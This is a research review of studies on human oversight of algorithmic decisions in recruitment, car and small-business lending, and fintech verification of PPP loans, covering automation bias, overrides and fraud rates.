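The best evidence of recruiters correcting a system comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about each vacancy. Since 2023 they have started with a list of 100 candidates recommended by AI, which they can use or ignore before searching for themselves. Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026).

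The researchers compared a woman's chance of being selected from the database with a man's. A ratio of 1 means equal chances, and a ratio below 1 means women were less likely to be selected. For the AI alone, they asked what would have happened if Jobindex had simply contacted the people at the top of its list.

| Candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Top of the AI's list, all vacancies | 0.699 |
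| People contacted when recruiters ignored the list | 0.813 |
| People contacted when recruiters used the list, in total | 0.854 |
| Of these, people found on the list | 0.791 |
| Of these, people found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

Recruiters and AI together produced a more balanced selection than either did alone. Kaya and Bogers suggest that looking through the recommendations improved later searches, though they could not establish how.

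The difficulty is that recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the vacancy's industry and how hard it looked to fill. Suppose a recruiter always contacts 14 women and 6 men for a nursing job, and 4 women and 16 men for an electrician's job, with or without the list. The recruiter uses the list for 60 nursing jobs and 40 electrician jobs, and ignores it for 40 nursing jobs and 60 electrician jobs. The recruiter would then contact 1,000 women and 1,000 men with the list, and 800 women and 1,200 men without it. The list would seem to have improved the gender balance even though it had changed nothing.

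The AI's own lists suggest that something like this happened at Jobindex. The ratio at the top of the AI's list was 0.710 for vacancies where recruiters used the list and 0.699 for all vacancies, which implies about 0.68 where they ignored it. Recruiters' choices had no effect on what the AI recommended, so this gap of about 0.03 presumably comes from differences between the vacancies. The gap between recruiters who used the list and those who ignored it was 0.04, so most of the apparent benefit of combining recruiters with the AI could come from the kinds of jobs they were filling.

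A comparison within the same vacancies avoids this problem. Where recruiters used the list, the ratio was 0.710 among the candidates at the top of it and 0.791 among those the recruiters contacted from it. Recruiters departed from the ranking in ways that left women better represented.

It is less clear that the recruiters were deliberately correcting a bias. Jobindex hides names, photos and gender in the search results, so recruiters may have been selecting on something else that happened to favour women. The study measures gender balance, not how suitable the candidates were, because Jobindex doesn't know which candidates employers hired. The more balanced selections did not get fewer positive replies from candidates, which is mildly reassuring.

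Jobindex's recruiters also had more options than Dell'Acqua's. On average, they looked at about 106 search results and opened 24 CVs for each vacancy, and they could leave the AI's list and search the whole database. Someone who can only accept or reject a recommendation cannot find a good candidate the system left out.

### Influence before the decision

In all of these studies, recruiters could see what the software recommended. When generative AI drafts the criteria or summarises the evidence, there may be no recommendation to override. The 22 recruiters who spoke to Surati and colleagues mostly believed they had the final say. One said, "I'm the deciding factor, right?" But several described relying on AI output they rarely checked.

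One recruiter used an AI tool as a first filter and felt no need to check whom it had removed. Another said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of applicants that a bot had approved, but she felt in control because she was responsible and had told the bot what to do. A third recruiter, who attached AI summaries of interviews to candidates' files for the hiring manager, said people very rarely went back to the transcript. The hiring manager may consider the candidate carefully but never learn of a good answer that the summary omitted.

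A mistake in the scoring criteria can affect every applicant at once. One director of recruitment described a team that had used an AI-written rubric without reviewing it. The seventh item covered something the interviewers had never asked about, and the resulting rankings were wrong. The director said nobody noticed because the item was neither first nor last. Even recruiters who scored every candidate carefully could have produced bad rankings with that rubric.

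Some recruiters set limits on AI. One said she did not trust it at all for screening, and another did not want it used in interviews. In one case, AI helped correct a person's judgment. A chief executive had been reluctant to hire an applicant because a colleague already knew her, but reconsidered after ChatGPT shortlisted her and she did well on a take-home test.

These accounts show how recruiters can lose influence without noticing, but not how often it happens. Surati and colleagues contacted 560 people through LinkedIn, 19 of whom took part, and found the other three participants through personal contacts and referrals. All 22 had used generative AI in hiring, so the sample leaves out recruiters who avoid it. The researchers also relied on what participants remembered and chose to disclose, and did not compare the AI's summaries with the original interviews.

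A large field experiment shows that AI can conduct job interviews without making recruiters' hiring decisions worse. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter or a voice AI, and let a third group choose between the two. Human recruiters then assessed every interview, along with a standardised test, and decided whom to hire.

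Jabarian and Henkel compared AI and human interviewers in a field study of applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, reports that the main comparison covered 53,660 applicants. Those interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer than those interviewed by people, and 18% more likely to start the job and stay for at least a month. Professional recruiters asked to predict the results had not expected AI to do better.

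The higher retention suggests that recruiters were choosing well, which the offers alone would not show because recruiters might just have been impressed by tidier interviews. Jabarian and Henkel also found no fall in the productivity of the people hired. Based on the transcripts, they attribute the improvement to consistency. Human interviewers varied in what they asked, whereas the AI covered topics more evenly and still responded to each applicant, so recruiters had more relevant information to judge.

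Automating the interview also shifted some of the work to the review stage. Recruiters took about twice as long to review interviews led by AI as those led by people, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. If automation displaced human review, recruiters would have spent less time on it. A different employer could have had the AI score the interviews too, and avoided the extra review time.

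In this experiment, though, the AI gathered information and recruiters made their own decisions. They had no recommendation to defer to, so the experiment does not test automation bias. It also covers only one recruitment firm and one kind of job, and about 7% of the AI interviews had technical problems.

### Conditions that favour correction

People seem better at resisting an AI's mistake when they can recognise it. Wilson and colleagues asked participants afterwards how important the AI's recommendations had been to them. When the AI was severely biased in line with familiar stereotypes, recommending White candidates for well-paid jobs and non-White candidates for low-paid ones, participants who answered "not important" had shifted their choices by only 4% on average. When an equally severe bias ran the other way, participants who gave that answer had shifted theirs by 49%, perhaps because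 they were watching for the familiar prejudice and did not expect its reverse.

This result comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis, so it is suggestive at best. It fits the rubric example, in which a mistake went unnoticed because it was in the middle of a list. It also means that people's own accounts are a poor guide to how independently they decide, since many participants who thought little of the AI's advice had followed it anyway.

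Surati and colleagues make a common proposal, suggesting that recruiters should have to explain their own reasoning before they see any AI output. This is sensible, because a recruiter who has already written "strong candidate" would need a reason to change it to "reject". But none of these studies tested the idea by showing some recruiters the recommendation first and others the application first. At Jobindex, recruiters saw the AI's list before doing their own searches, and those later searches produced the most balanced results. The order may matter less than whether recruiters also search for themselves.

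In the experiment on racial bias, half of the participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before choosing candidates, and the other half took it afterwards. Those who took it first made choices that were about 13% less stereotypical, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

Extra effort helps only if it gives the reviewer information the machine lacks. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent 50% longer on each application with the 75% system but were no more accurate than the system alone. They had much the same limited information as the system. Reviewers can find facts the software never had by interviewing the candidate, phoning a referee or searching the wider database. They may also know something useful about the job, for example that a team no longer uses the programming language in its own advertisement.

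Effort is also the condition that cost-cutting threatens most directly. Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy when it is busy. Kaya and Bogers think this may explain why the balance of the recruiters' selections varied from month to month, but they did not test it. If they are right, an employer could weaken its recruiters' corrections by giving them more vacancies, without laying any of them off.

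Accountability is the condition with the least evidence. The recruiter who moved applicants on "almost blindly" felt responsible for the result, so feeling responsible is evidently not enough to make someone check. A financial stake might do more, but Dell'Acqua offered every recruiter the accuracy bonus, so there is no group without it for comparison. The participants in the experiment on racial bias had no such bonus and followed the AI more closely, but the two experiments differed in so many other ways that the bonus may have played no part.

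An employer can hold recruiters to account for their overrides only if it knows which ones were right. Dell'Acqua could tell recruiters during practice whether they were right, because the people behind the applications had taken a maths test. An ordinary employer seldom can, because it doesn't see how the applicants it rejected would have performed (the selective labels problem), so a recruiter can go on making the same bad override for years. Lenders at least have a clear measure for the people they accept, which is whether they repay the loan.

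## What happened to loan decisions when people were removed or brought back

Lending is the easiest of the three sectors in which to test what happens when people stop making the decisions, because a lender learns within a few years whether most of its borrowers repay. One American car lender used software and human underwriters side by side. Other lenders entered the pandemic with different mixes of software and human underwriting. A Chinese lender removed loan officers from its decisions entirely, then brought in new ones two and a half years later.

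### A random split at a car lender

Most Americans who borrow to buy a car do so through the dealer, who sends the application to several lenders that compete for the loan. In 2013 one of the ten largest car lenders introduced software that could decide on applications without an underwriter, the employee who assesses them. The lender gave each application an even chance of going to an underwriter or to the software. It split about 2 million applications from some 4,000 dealers this way, and about 140,000 became loans. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) compared how those loans turned out.

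The random split matters because it gave software and people the same mix of borrowers. Lenders usually give them different kinds, and if software handles the easy ones, its loans will default less often even if it judges applications badly.

The software's loans earned a profit of about 29.1%, compared with 26.4% for the underwriters' loans, a relative gain of 10.2%. Its borrowers defaulted 1.6 percentage points less often, a relative fall of 6.8%. This implies default rates of roughly 22% for the software's loans and 23.5% for the underwriters', so both sets of loans were risky.

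One of the two explanations Jansen and colleagues offer is that underwriters struggled with complex applications. The researchers scored each loan by how hard its outcome was to predict. The final version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that people and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but as loans became riskier and more complex, the underwriters' results got much worse while the software's stayed fairly stable.

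This result counts against the common plan of automating the easy cases and leaving the hard ones to people. It is consistent with Liu (2020), who found in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* that a machine learning model substantially outperformed a small-business lender's officers at using the coded information in the file. But "complex" in the car loan study means hard to predict, and an underwriter might have an advantage with such a case only if they know something that isn't in the credit report the software uses.

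The other explanation is a conflict of interest between the underwriter and the employer. When a loan to a high-risk borrower exceeded 125% of the car's value, the lender required an exception and a higher interest rate. For a $20,000 car, that limit would be $25,000. An underwriter who wanted to win the dealer's business therefore had a reason to favour risky loans just below the limit.

Underwriters seem to have worked around the 125% rule, which was a quality check. Just under the limit, they accepted riskier borrowers and cut their interest rates by 0.27 points more than the software did. After three years, the software's loans in this narrow band had a default rate 8 points lower than the underwriters', and its profit advantage was 7.5 points, nearly three times the average. Taking the underwriters out of the decision made the check more effective, the opposite of what the displacement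 claim predicts.

Some of the lender's extra profit from the software came from charging borrowers more. The software's interest rates were 0.44 percentage points higher on average, and still 0.29 points higher after Jansen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the borrowers, cars and loans.

The profit figures are also averages per loan, not total profit. If, for example, the underwriters made 100 loans at a profit of 26.4% and the software made only 90 loans of the same size at 29.1%, total profit would be almost the same. Because the underwriters offered lower rates, they may also have won different customers from the same pool of applications. The experiment fairly tests which method produced better loans for this lender, but it tests less directly which was better at judging a given applicant.

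### The pandemic

The software in that experiment worked in a fairly stable economy. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) examined what happened to American car loans when the economy became unstable.

No lender randomised its applications for Khoei, so she used the fact that some lenders automate many more decisions once a borrower's credit score passes a certain point. If that point were 720, borrowers with scores of 719 and 721 would be nearly identical, but software would be more likely to decide the second borrower's loan. She compared borrowers on either side of such thresholds before and after the pandemic began.

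Before the pandemic, she found no significant difference in defaults between automated loans and loans that people had approved. That agrees with the car lender's experiment, since her thresholds were at fairly high credit scores, where underwriters had done about as well as the automated system. After the pandemic began, defaults on automated loans rose relative to those on loans that people had approved.

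Khoei attributes this to models trained on data that included nothing like the pandemic. The mix of borrowers hardly changed, but underwriters began approving smaller loans, for shorter periods and for a lower share of the car's value, while the software carried on much as before. She suggests that underwriters also foresaw layoffs in the worst-hit industries and gave less weight to credit scores that payment holidays had inflated. The loan records show the tighter terms, but the underwriters' reasoning is her interpretation.

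She then compared fully automated lenders with lenders that used both methods, which let her include borrowers with low scores. The fully automated lenders' results again got worse relative to those of the mixed lenders, mainly among borrowers with lower incomes, lower credit scores and loans that were large relative to the car's value. These groups overlap with those for which software had its biggest advantage in the earlier experiment. This comparison is weaker than the first because lenders that automate everything may differ from the others in many ways.

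Tighter standards reduce defaults even without better judgement, so Khoei's results do not prove that underwriters became better at telling good borrowers from bad. A lender could also have set its software to lend less, and the underwriters' advantage may have been that they reacted sooner.

Lenders that used both methods moved a modest number of decisions from software to people. Khoei attributes the limited shift to existing underwriters having little spare time and new ones being slow and expensive to recruit, especially during a pandemic. She does not show that earlier automation caused the shortage. Still, a lender that had automated everything would have had no underwriters to turn to, and would have discovered the problem only when it needed them.

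### A Chinese lender that changed its mind

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a company in Zhejiang Province that lends to small business owners. From 2016 to 2020, its loan officers made the decisions, using financial records and "soft" information such as a borrower's reputation. From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI system assessed every application without human intervention. Since then, the AI has made a recommendation and a loan officer has made the final decision.

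The company brought the officers back because it needed to know more about each borrower and thought people could find out. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so the AI could no longer make up for a high risk of default by charging more. Competition was also pushing the company towards a broader range of small businesses, about which financial records presumably revealed less. The company had not decided that applicants deserved a hearing, and no regulator had demanded human review.

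The officers the lender hired in 2023 were experienced, but they came from other financial institutions and were not the people who had made its loan decisions before 2021.

Under the new arrangement, an employee called a customer officer helps the applicant apply and collects basic information. The AI combines this with more than 20,000 variables from credit records and other sources. It recommends approval or refusal, along with an amount, an interest rate and a term. The company then assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who usually meets online with the applicant and the customer officer for about 30 minutes. The loan officer can change any part of the recommendation and must record the reasons.

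This is full human review, in which the reviewer has information, time and authority. It also takes a lot of officers' time. The average officer approved 792 loans in 2024, and half-hour meetings for those loans alone would take about ten working weeks.

Of the loans in the study, 61% went to applicants whom officers approved against the AI's recommendation, but the company told the researchers that officers rarely refused anyone the AI had approved. Human review at this lender therefore mainly added approvals, and an AI-only system making the same recommendations would have turned most of these borrowers away.

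### How much the officers added

To find out whether the officers were worth having, Chen and colleagues estimated what the company would have earned by following the AI. They couldn't measure this directly because their data cover loans approved in 2024, when officers made every final decision. The final sample contained 18,490 loans and 24 officers.

They started with the actual profit on each loan, which is the present value of everything the borrower repaid minus the amount lent. They then estimated the profit under the AI's terms and calculated

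added profit (%) = 100 × (actual profit − estimated AI profit) ÷ amount actually borrowed.

In Chen and colleagues' worked example, the estimated gain from the officer's decision depends heavily on how much the borrower would have taken under the AI's limit. The AI recommended a credit limit of ¥100,000 at 15.8% interest, but the officer approved ¥200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower took ¥100,000, and the company made ¥5,933. Chen and colleagues assume that people borrow in proportion to their limit, so this borrower would have taken only ¥50,000 under the AI's limit, earning the company ¥3,491 at the AI's rate. On that assumption, the officer's decision added ¥2,442, or 2.44% of the amount borrowed.

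But the AI's limit would have allowed the borrower to take the full ¥100,000. If the borrower had done so at 15.8%, the company would have made about ¥6,982, and the officer's decision would have cost it about ¥1,050. Whether the officer's decision made or lost the company money therefore depends on how much we assume the borrower would have taken under the AI's limit.

Chen and colleagues defend their assumption by noting that borrowers with higher limits borrow more, and the relationship is strong in their data. That may be partly because officers give higher limits to people who want larger loans. When the researchers instead assumed that people borrow a fixed amount if their limit allows it, their findings about when officers help became much weaker.

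By the main estimate, officers raised the average profit per loan about 9%, from ¥12,109 to ¥13,153. They did this largely by lending more. Their average credit limit was 27% higher than the AI's, and they also charged less and lent for longer. In about 43% of cases, the officer's changes reduced the estimated profit.

Liu (2026), who had compared officers with a machine learning model in 2020, raised a more basic objection in a discussion of the study. The estimate assumes that a borrower who defaulted on the officer's terms would also have defaulted on the AI's. If the AI recommends a small loan, the officer doubles it and the borrower defaults, the calculation assumes the smaller loan would have failed too, though the borrower might have been able to afford it. If the AI recommended refusing the loan, the calculation assumes the money would have gone to a hypothetical borrower who also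 defaulted. Both assumptions make the officer's mistake look less costly than it was.

Chen and colleagues reply in part by repeating the analysis on loans that did not default, and most of their findings hold. That reduces the problem for those loans, but a second opinion from the AI might have been most useful on the loans that did default. The average gain of 9% is therefore less certain than the conclusion that officers' decisions varied widely in quality.

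### When the officers helped

The officers' written reasons show what they had learned from the meetings. One noted that a borrower's son supported the family business and might help with repayments. Another wrote that a borrower's debts had grown because of a home renovation that was now complete. Chen and colleagues sorted these comments by topic and compared the added profit on loans with and without each feature. The table converts their estimates into yuan per ¥100 borrowed.

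| Feature of the loan or decision | Difference in added profit |
|---|---|
| Comments mention family support | +0.46 |
| Comments explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +0.22 |
| Officer approved it at a peak hour | −0.23 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | −0.48 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in number of approvals | −0.70 |
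| Officer and borrower came from the same province | −1.00 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | −1.47 |

Officers added more when they had learned information the AI did not have, and less when they were tired, hurried or inclined to be generous. The company had encouraged them to hurry with a large screen in the meeting room that showed each officer's progress in real time.

The researchers interpreted two of the rows as signs of "algorithm aversion", an unwillingness to rely on software even when it performs better. Borrowers with several loans are complicated cases that suit the AI because it has all the figures. One officer said that after more than ten years of experience, "we have better judgement than the model".

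Asking for documents again is harder to interpret. It may show distrust of the AI, but it is also an ordinary quality check that an officer might make because something in the meeting sounded wrong. In that case the loan was doubtful before the officer asked. The effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the other features.

Liu points out that all these comparisons include only loans that officers approved. Applications in which an officer heard about a supportive son and still refused the loan are missing from the data. If officers approved such applicants only when the rest of the story was good, family support would look more useful than it was.

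In July 2024 the company began judging its officers equally on the number of loans they approved and the default rate on loans from the previous 12 months. Until then it had no formal rule about the quality of their loans. After the change, information about family support and business prospects became more useful, and officers' ties to borrowers from their own province no longer did clear harm. But falling behind colleagues did more harm than before, as did departing from the AI's advice on borrowers with several loans, and harm from peak hours became apparent for the first time. Officers with more to lose from a bad loan seem to have worked harder and trusted the AI less, including when they should have trusted it.

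It is hard to credit the new rule with all of this because, at about the same time, the company separated the department that approved loans from the one that recruited borrowers. Until then, one executive had managed both, which could by itself have encouraged officers to approve too much.

### Experiments on overriding the software

Two sets of experiments varied how people worked with the software, which avoids having to guess what would have happened otherwise.

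Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, worked with a company that supplies credit scores to businesses that let their customers pay later. The scoring software recommends a credit limit for each customer. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of 428 such lenders an on-screen slider to adjust the limit to reflect their "expertise and private information". The other lenders saw only the recommendation, though they could still depart from it. Lenders with the slider increased their departures by 18% more than the others did.

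The slider did not lead lenders to lend more overall, but they moved credit from some customers to others. Any improvement therefore came from better choices about who got credit, whereas the Chinese officers' added profit came largely from larger loans. Customers of the lenders with sliders later paid more promptly and had better credit scores.

Almost all of the improvement in credit risk came from private firms with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. For private firms that did use social media, the extra discretion made no detectable difference. Costello and colleagues suggest that the software could already use public information to replace much of a lender's personal knowledge, even for small private firms, where one would expect that knowledge to matter most. That was in 2019, and models now have access to far more information.

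Letting lenders override the model worsened credit risk where several lenders were competing for the same customer. But sales to those customers also grew more, so the lenders may have accepted the risk on purpose. The model was built to predict late payment, but lenders also cared about winning orders, so an override that raises the risk of late payment can still be a sensible decision. Costello sat on the scoring company's advisory board, and the experiment was too short to show the long-run effects.

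Tian Lu, of Arizona State University, and colleagues ran experiments at microlenders, which make small personal loans. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Yingjie Zhang varied how much information the human evaluators saw and whether the software explained its recommendations. Evaluators improved on the software only when they had both the explanations and the larger amount of information. *Better Together*, the university's account of the experiment, gives the default rates with the larger amount of information as 10.6% for people alone, 5.2% for software alone and 3.1% for people who saw the software's explanations.

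The explanations seem to have made evaluators reconsider facts they had overlooked. The software had relied heavily on spending on online games, which men are more likely to play, and this biased its decisions by gender. Evaluators who saw the explanations reduced the bias.

*The Power of Disagreement* examines the overrides more closely. Lu and colleagues again varied the amount of information and whether evaluators saw the software's reasons, and found that people and software together made better decisions than either did alone. Greater differences between how evaluators and the software judged applications led to more disagreement, but not to better decisions. Disagreement was more useful when the software's recommendation seemed to conflict with its reasons, such as a recommendation to refuse someone that listed a long record of prompt repayment among its main reasons.

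Lu told ASU News, in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, that the software was already highly accurate and that the gains came from correcting a fairly small number of mistakes. Evaluators who saw the software's reasons did not disagree with it much more often, but they were better at choosing when to disagree. They wrongly refused fewer applicants without approving significantly more risky loans. Disagreeing too often made decisions worse, as it did for the recruiters who often overrode a fairly accurate hiring system.

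A lender may lose money by overturning refusals even when most of those applicants repay. If a default costs three times as much as a good loan earns, overturning a refusal is worthwhile only when the applicant has a better than 75% chance of repaying. An evaluator who approved ten refused applicants, seven of whom repaid, would have corrected seven wrongful refusals but lost the lender money.

### What repayment does not reveal

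Lu's finding on wrongful refusals is unusual because default and profit figures cover only loans that were made. In the American car loan experiment, about 93% of the 2 million applications never became loans, either because the lender refused them or because the deal went elsewhere, so those figures describe only the other 7%. This selective labels problem is worse at the Chinese lender, because privacy law bars the company from keeping information about refused applicants.

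In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2019) found an indirect way to detect some wrongful refusals. They studied a high-cost British lender that assigned applications to examiners more or less at random. Some examiners were more lenient than others, so one might approve an applicant whom another would refuse. If the immigrants among these borderline applicants prove more profitable than the rest, the examiners must have held immigrants to a higher standard and refused some who were worth lending to.

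Dobbie and colleagues found that loan examiners were biased against immigrant and older applicants. The bias showed up in long-run profit but not in the short-run measure the company used to judge its examiners. Human review therefore also produced wrongful refusals, and an examiner could have refused good applicants for years while keeping a good record.

A fair decision can also look like a mistake when it is judged by profit. In an experiment in Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans using an AI's predictions. When explanations showed that the AI had marked down borrowers for being female or non-White, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have maximised profit. But participants whose bonus depended on repayment asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations.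 Paying people for good loans, as the Chinese lender began to do, may discourage them from looking for this kind of unfairness.

A loan could be profitable and count in the officer's favour even if it went badly for the borrower. The Chinese company rarely lost the money it had lent, partly because China has no personal bankruptcy and partly because of how the company collected debts. If a borrower stopped paying, the company's collectors might contact relatives, acquaintances and business partners to shame the borrower into paying.

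These figures also don't measure whether anyone listened to the applicant. At the Chinese lender, a business owner involved in a lawsuit can now explain it to a person who has the power to approve the loan. Between 2021 and mid-2023, the AI would have decided without that conversation. The lender's accounts show the meeting as profit if the explanation changes the decision and the loan is repaid, but only as half an hour of staff time if the officer listens carefully and still refuses.

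## Whether automated lenders verified less

A lender with an excellent risk model can still lend to someone who invented their salary, because the model predicts whether a person with that salary will repay and does not verify that the salary is real. The repayment figures from the American car lender and the Chinese lender are weak evidence about verification, because borrowers can repay or default whether or not they were honest.

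Almost all of the work that the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) required of lenders was verification, because they did not have to assess whether a business could repay. Between April 2020 and May 2021, American lenders made nearly $800 billion of government-guaranteed PPP loans to help small businesses keep paying their staff through the pandemic. The government forgave most of the loans. Lenders had to collect the borrower's signed declarations, confirm that the business had employees in February 2020, confirm its monthly payroll and follow anti-money-laundering rules, which include checking identity. In 2022 the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a Democratic-led panel of the House of Representatives, reported on how online lenders had handled the loans.

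Financial technology companies, or fintechs, take applications online and process them largely with software. They made 1.4% of PPP loans in the first week and over 70% by the end of April 2021.

### Signs of a false application

*Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?* (Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan, 2021) compared the loan records with other databases and looked for four main warning signs. The table gives the rates from the paper's first draft. The last column adjusts for differences in location, industry, business type and loan size.

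| Warning sign | Rate at traditional lenders | Extra at fintechs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Company missing from the state register, dissolved, or registered too late to qualify | about 4% | 2.8 |
| Several loans to the same home address | about 5% | 2.9 |
| Pay per employee over three times the local average for the industry | about 10% | 9.4 |
| At least three more employees claimed in another relief programme | about 5% | 5.9 |

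The researchers worked out pay from the size of the loan. A business could borrow 2.5 times its monthly payroll, so a loan of $20,833 to a business with one employee implies a salary of $100,000, the most the programme would cover. The last sign was a mismatch between the number of employees a business reported for its PPP loan and the number it reported to the other programme. That programme paid $1,000 per employee, up to $10,000, which gave applicants a reason to exaggerate how many people they employed. A business that claimed ten employees there and one for its PPP loan had probably misreported at least once.

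Each warning sign can have an innocent explanation, such as a misspelt company name, so Griffin and colleagues looked for patterns that honest mistakes would not produce. Fintech loans had more warning signs as implied pay approached the $100,000 salary cap, and sharply fewer above it. Spelling mistakes should not depend on the cap, but someone inventing a payroll would want to claim the maximum. The researchers also compared the number of loans with census counts of businesses. One lender, Cross River, made 4,388 loans to supposed insurance agencies in Cook County, Illinois, where the census had counted 2,207 agencies.

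In the first draft, 31.4% of fintech loans and 11.6% of traditional ones had at least one sign. Capital Plus, one of the largest fintech lenders, objected that the data included loans it had never made. It said it had declined more than 20% of the loans that the government's website marked as approved or funded, according to Financial Advisor's *Fintechs Found To Be Much More Likely To OK Suspicious PPP Loans*.

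Later estimates are lower. *Testimony by Professor John M. Griffin* (2022) put the total at 1.41 million suspicious loans worth $64.2 billion. Griffin also runs a firm that investigates financial fraud. The McCombs School of Business's *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes* gives revised rates of 12% for all loans and 23% for fintech loans. Fintechs made about a third of the loans, so the rate at traditional lenders must have been around 7%.

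These rates are an imperfect measure of how carefully lenders checked. A lender could have looked up a company in the state register, but would not normally have known what the applicant had told another programme or that a different lender had just approved a loan to the same address. Among fintech borrowers with several loans at one address, 66% had split them between lenders.

Fraudsters also chose where to apply. The Select Subcommittee reports that police recorded gang members in Florida recommending particular fintech sites to each other. Suppose two lenders each receive 100 fake applications, and one stops 90 while the other stops 80. The second approves twice as many fakes. If fraudsters learn this and send 150 applications to the second lender and 50 to the first, the second approves six times as many (30 against 5), although neither lender has changed its checks. The gap between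 fintechs and banks may therefore exaggerate the difference in how well they verified.

### Inside three fintechs

The Select Subcommittee obtained internal documents that show more directly what some fintechs checked. Kabbage, an established online lender, fits the displacement claim best. It cut the teams mainly responsible for fraud reviews from 84 people in April 2020 to 42 in June, and funded about $3.1 billion of PPP loans in May and June. But it also passed work to temporary contractors, so the total number of reviewers may have fallen by less than half. It is also unclear whether automation was the reason for the cuts. Kabbage had begun furloughing staff in March because it expected the pandemic to reduce its business.

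Kabbage's automated checks missed forged tax forms from one fraud ring, which requested the same amount each time. The banks receiving the money caught the forgeries. In another case, the software found problems but Kabbage approved the loan anyway. A search of public records could not verify the name, address or phone number of a supposed strawberry farm, and the results included a warning that the address might be a house. The application was still marked "Verified". The house belonged to a bank president, who denied owning a strawberry farm.

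Blueacorn, a company founded in April 2020 to process PPP loans, relied heavily on human reviewers as well as software. Former reviewers told the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that they had no training in underwriting and that managers expected each review to take less than 30 seconds. Blueacorn received over $1 billion in fees and spent $8.6 million on preventing fraud and $13.7 million on checking eligibility. The reviewers spoke anonymously, but the spending figures support their account. Blueacorn's human review was largely nominal, so adding reviewers without giving them training and more time would probably have achieved little.

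Bluevine, another online lender, improved its checks under pressure from its partner, Celtic Bank. Celtic met Bluevine's staff several times a week, tracked confirmed fraud and pressed for new software and more manual review. Bluevine then tested the new checks on fraudulent applications it had already approved and found that they would have caught 78% of them. The result is encouraging, but Bluevine had presumably designed the checks with those frauds in mind, and the test did not measure how many honest applicants they would have stopped.

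Celtic's own estimates look even better, with fraud accounting for 8.54% of the money in Bluevine's first loans to businesses and 0.08% in second loans. But only businesses that had already received a first loan could get a second, and Bluevine had identified many of the fraudsters by then. Some fraud in the newer loans may also not have been discovered yet. Better checks probably explain some, but not all, of the fall.

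### Businesses that gained access

Careful verification doesn't help a business that can't find a lender. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) found that Black-owned businesses got their PPP loans mainly from automated fintechs, especially in areas with high racial hostility. These businesses were least likely to borrow from small and mid-sized banks, where, according to NBER's *Racial Disparities in Paycheck Protection Program Lending* (2021), subjective judgement had the most influence.

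The more persuasive evidence is that traditional banks' lending to Black-owned businesses increased after they automated their loan processing. This suggests that automation itself mattered, not just the differences between fintechs and banks. Howell and colleagues give three reasons: automation made small loans cheaper to process, let banks reach more places and removed some opportunities for human bias. They also concluded that differences in fraud could not fully explain their findings. They disclose in their 2021 slides, *Automation Can Mitigate Racial Disparities in Small Business Lending*, that one of them, David Snitkof, worked for Ocrolus, which sells software that analyses loan documents.

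Both sets of findings can be true, because automation could have reduced wrongful refusals of Black-owned businesses while weak verification increased wrongful acceptances of fake ones. A lender that restored the old manual process to stop fraud might therefore also bring back those refusals. Comparing banks that automated with similar banks that did not would test the displacement claim better than comparing banks with fintechs. If the share of suspicious loans rose at the first group after they automated but stayed flat at the second, that would be good evidence that automation weakened the first group's checks.

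### Whether the guarantee was to blame

The main rival explanation is that the government gave lenders no reason to verify. The Cato Institute's *Fintech Fraud or Federal Failure?* argues that the guarantee removed "any incentive for the lender to carefully review the risks". A Kabbage manager likewise told fraud analysts that "the risk here is not ours". A whistleblower at a fintech told the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight that the company had little incentive to do oversight, according to the group's *The Promise and Peril of Fintech Companies in Small Business Lending Programs*.

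The fees gave lenders a further reason to approve, since they earned nothing from applications they rejected. In 2020 the government paid lenders 5% on small loans, or $1,042 on a loan of $20,833. For 2021 it changed the fee on loans of up to $50,000 to half the loan or $2,500, whichever was less, so a lender now earned $2,500 on the same loan.

Suspicious lending by fintechs rose after the fees increased. In the published version of their research, Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023) estimate that it was four times as high in 2021 as at the start of the programme. The increase is also evidence against blaming the initial rush, since lenders had had a year to improve their checks. But it doesn't prove that the higher fee was the cause, because new lenders had joined and fraudsters had also had a year to learn.

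Differences between lenders are a better test, because every lender had the same guarantee and the same fee schedule. These are the shares of loans with at least one of the four main warning signs in the first draft of the study:

| Lender | Loans with a warning sign |
|---|---|
| Capital Plus | 51.7% |
| Prestamos | 46.5% |
| Harvest | 38.2% |
| Cross River | 28.7% |
| All lenders, including banks | 17.3% |
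| Square, Intuit and Capital One | well below average |

The study classes all the lenders named in the table as fintechs, but their results differed widely. This suggests that the guarantee alone did not determine how carefully lenders checked. Online lending alone does not seem to have caused the problem either, since Square and Intuit did not do badly.

Square and Intuit already provided payment, accounting or payroll services to many small businesses, so they had records to check applications against. They also had an incentive to check, because they could lose existing business if they became known for fraud. Both companies had the records and the incentive, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Capital Plus and Prestamos, by contrast, had delegated most of their checks to Blueacorn.

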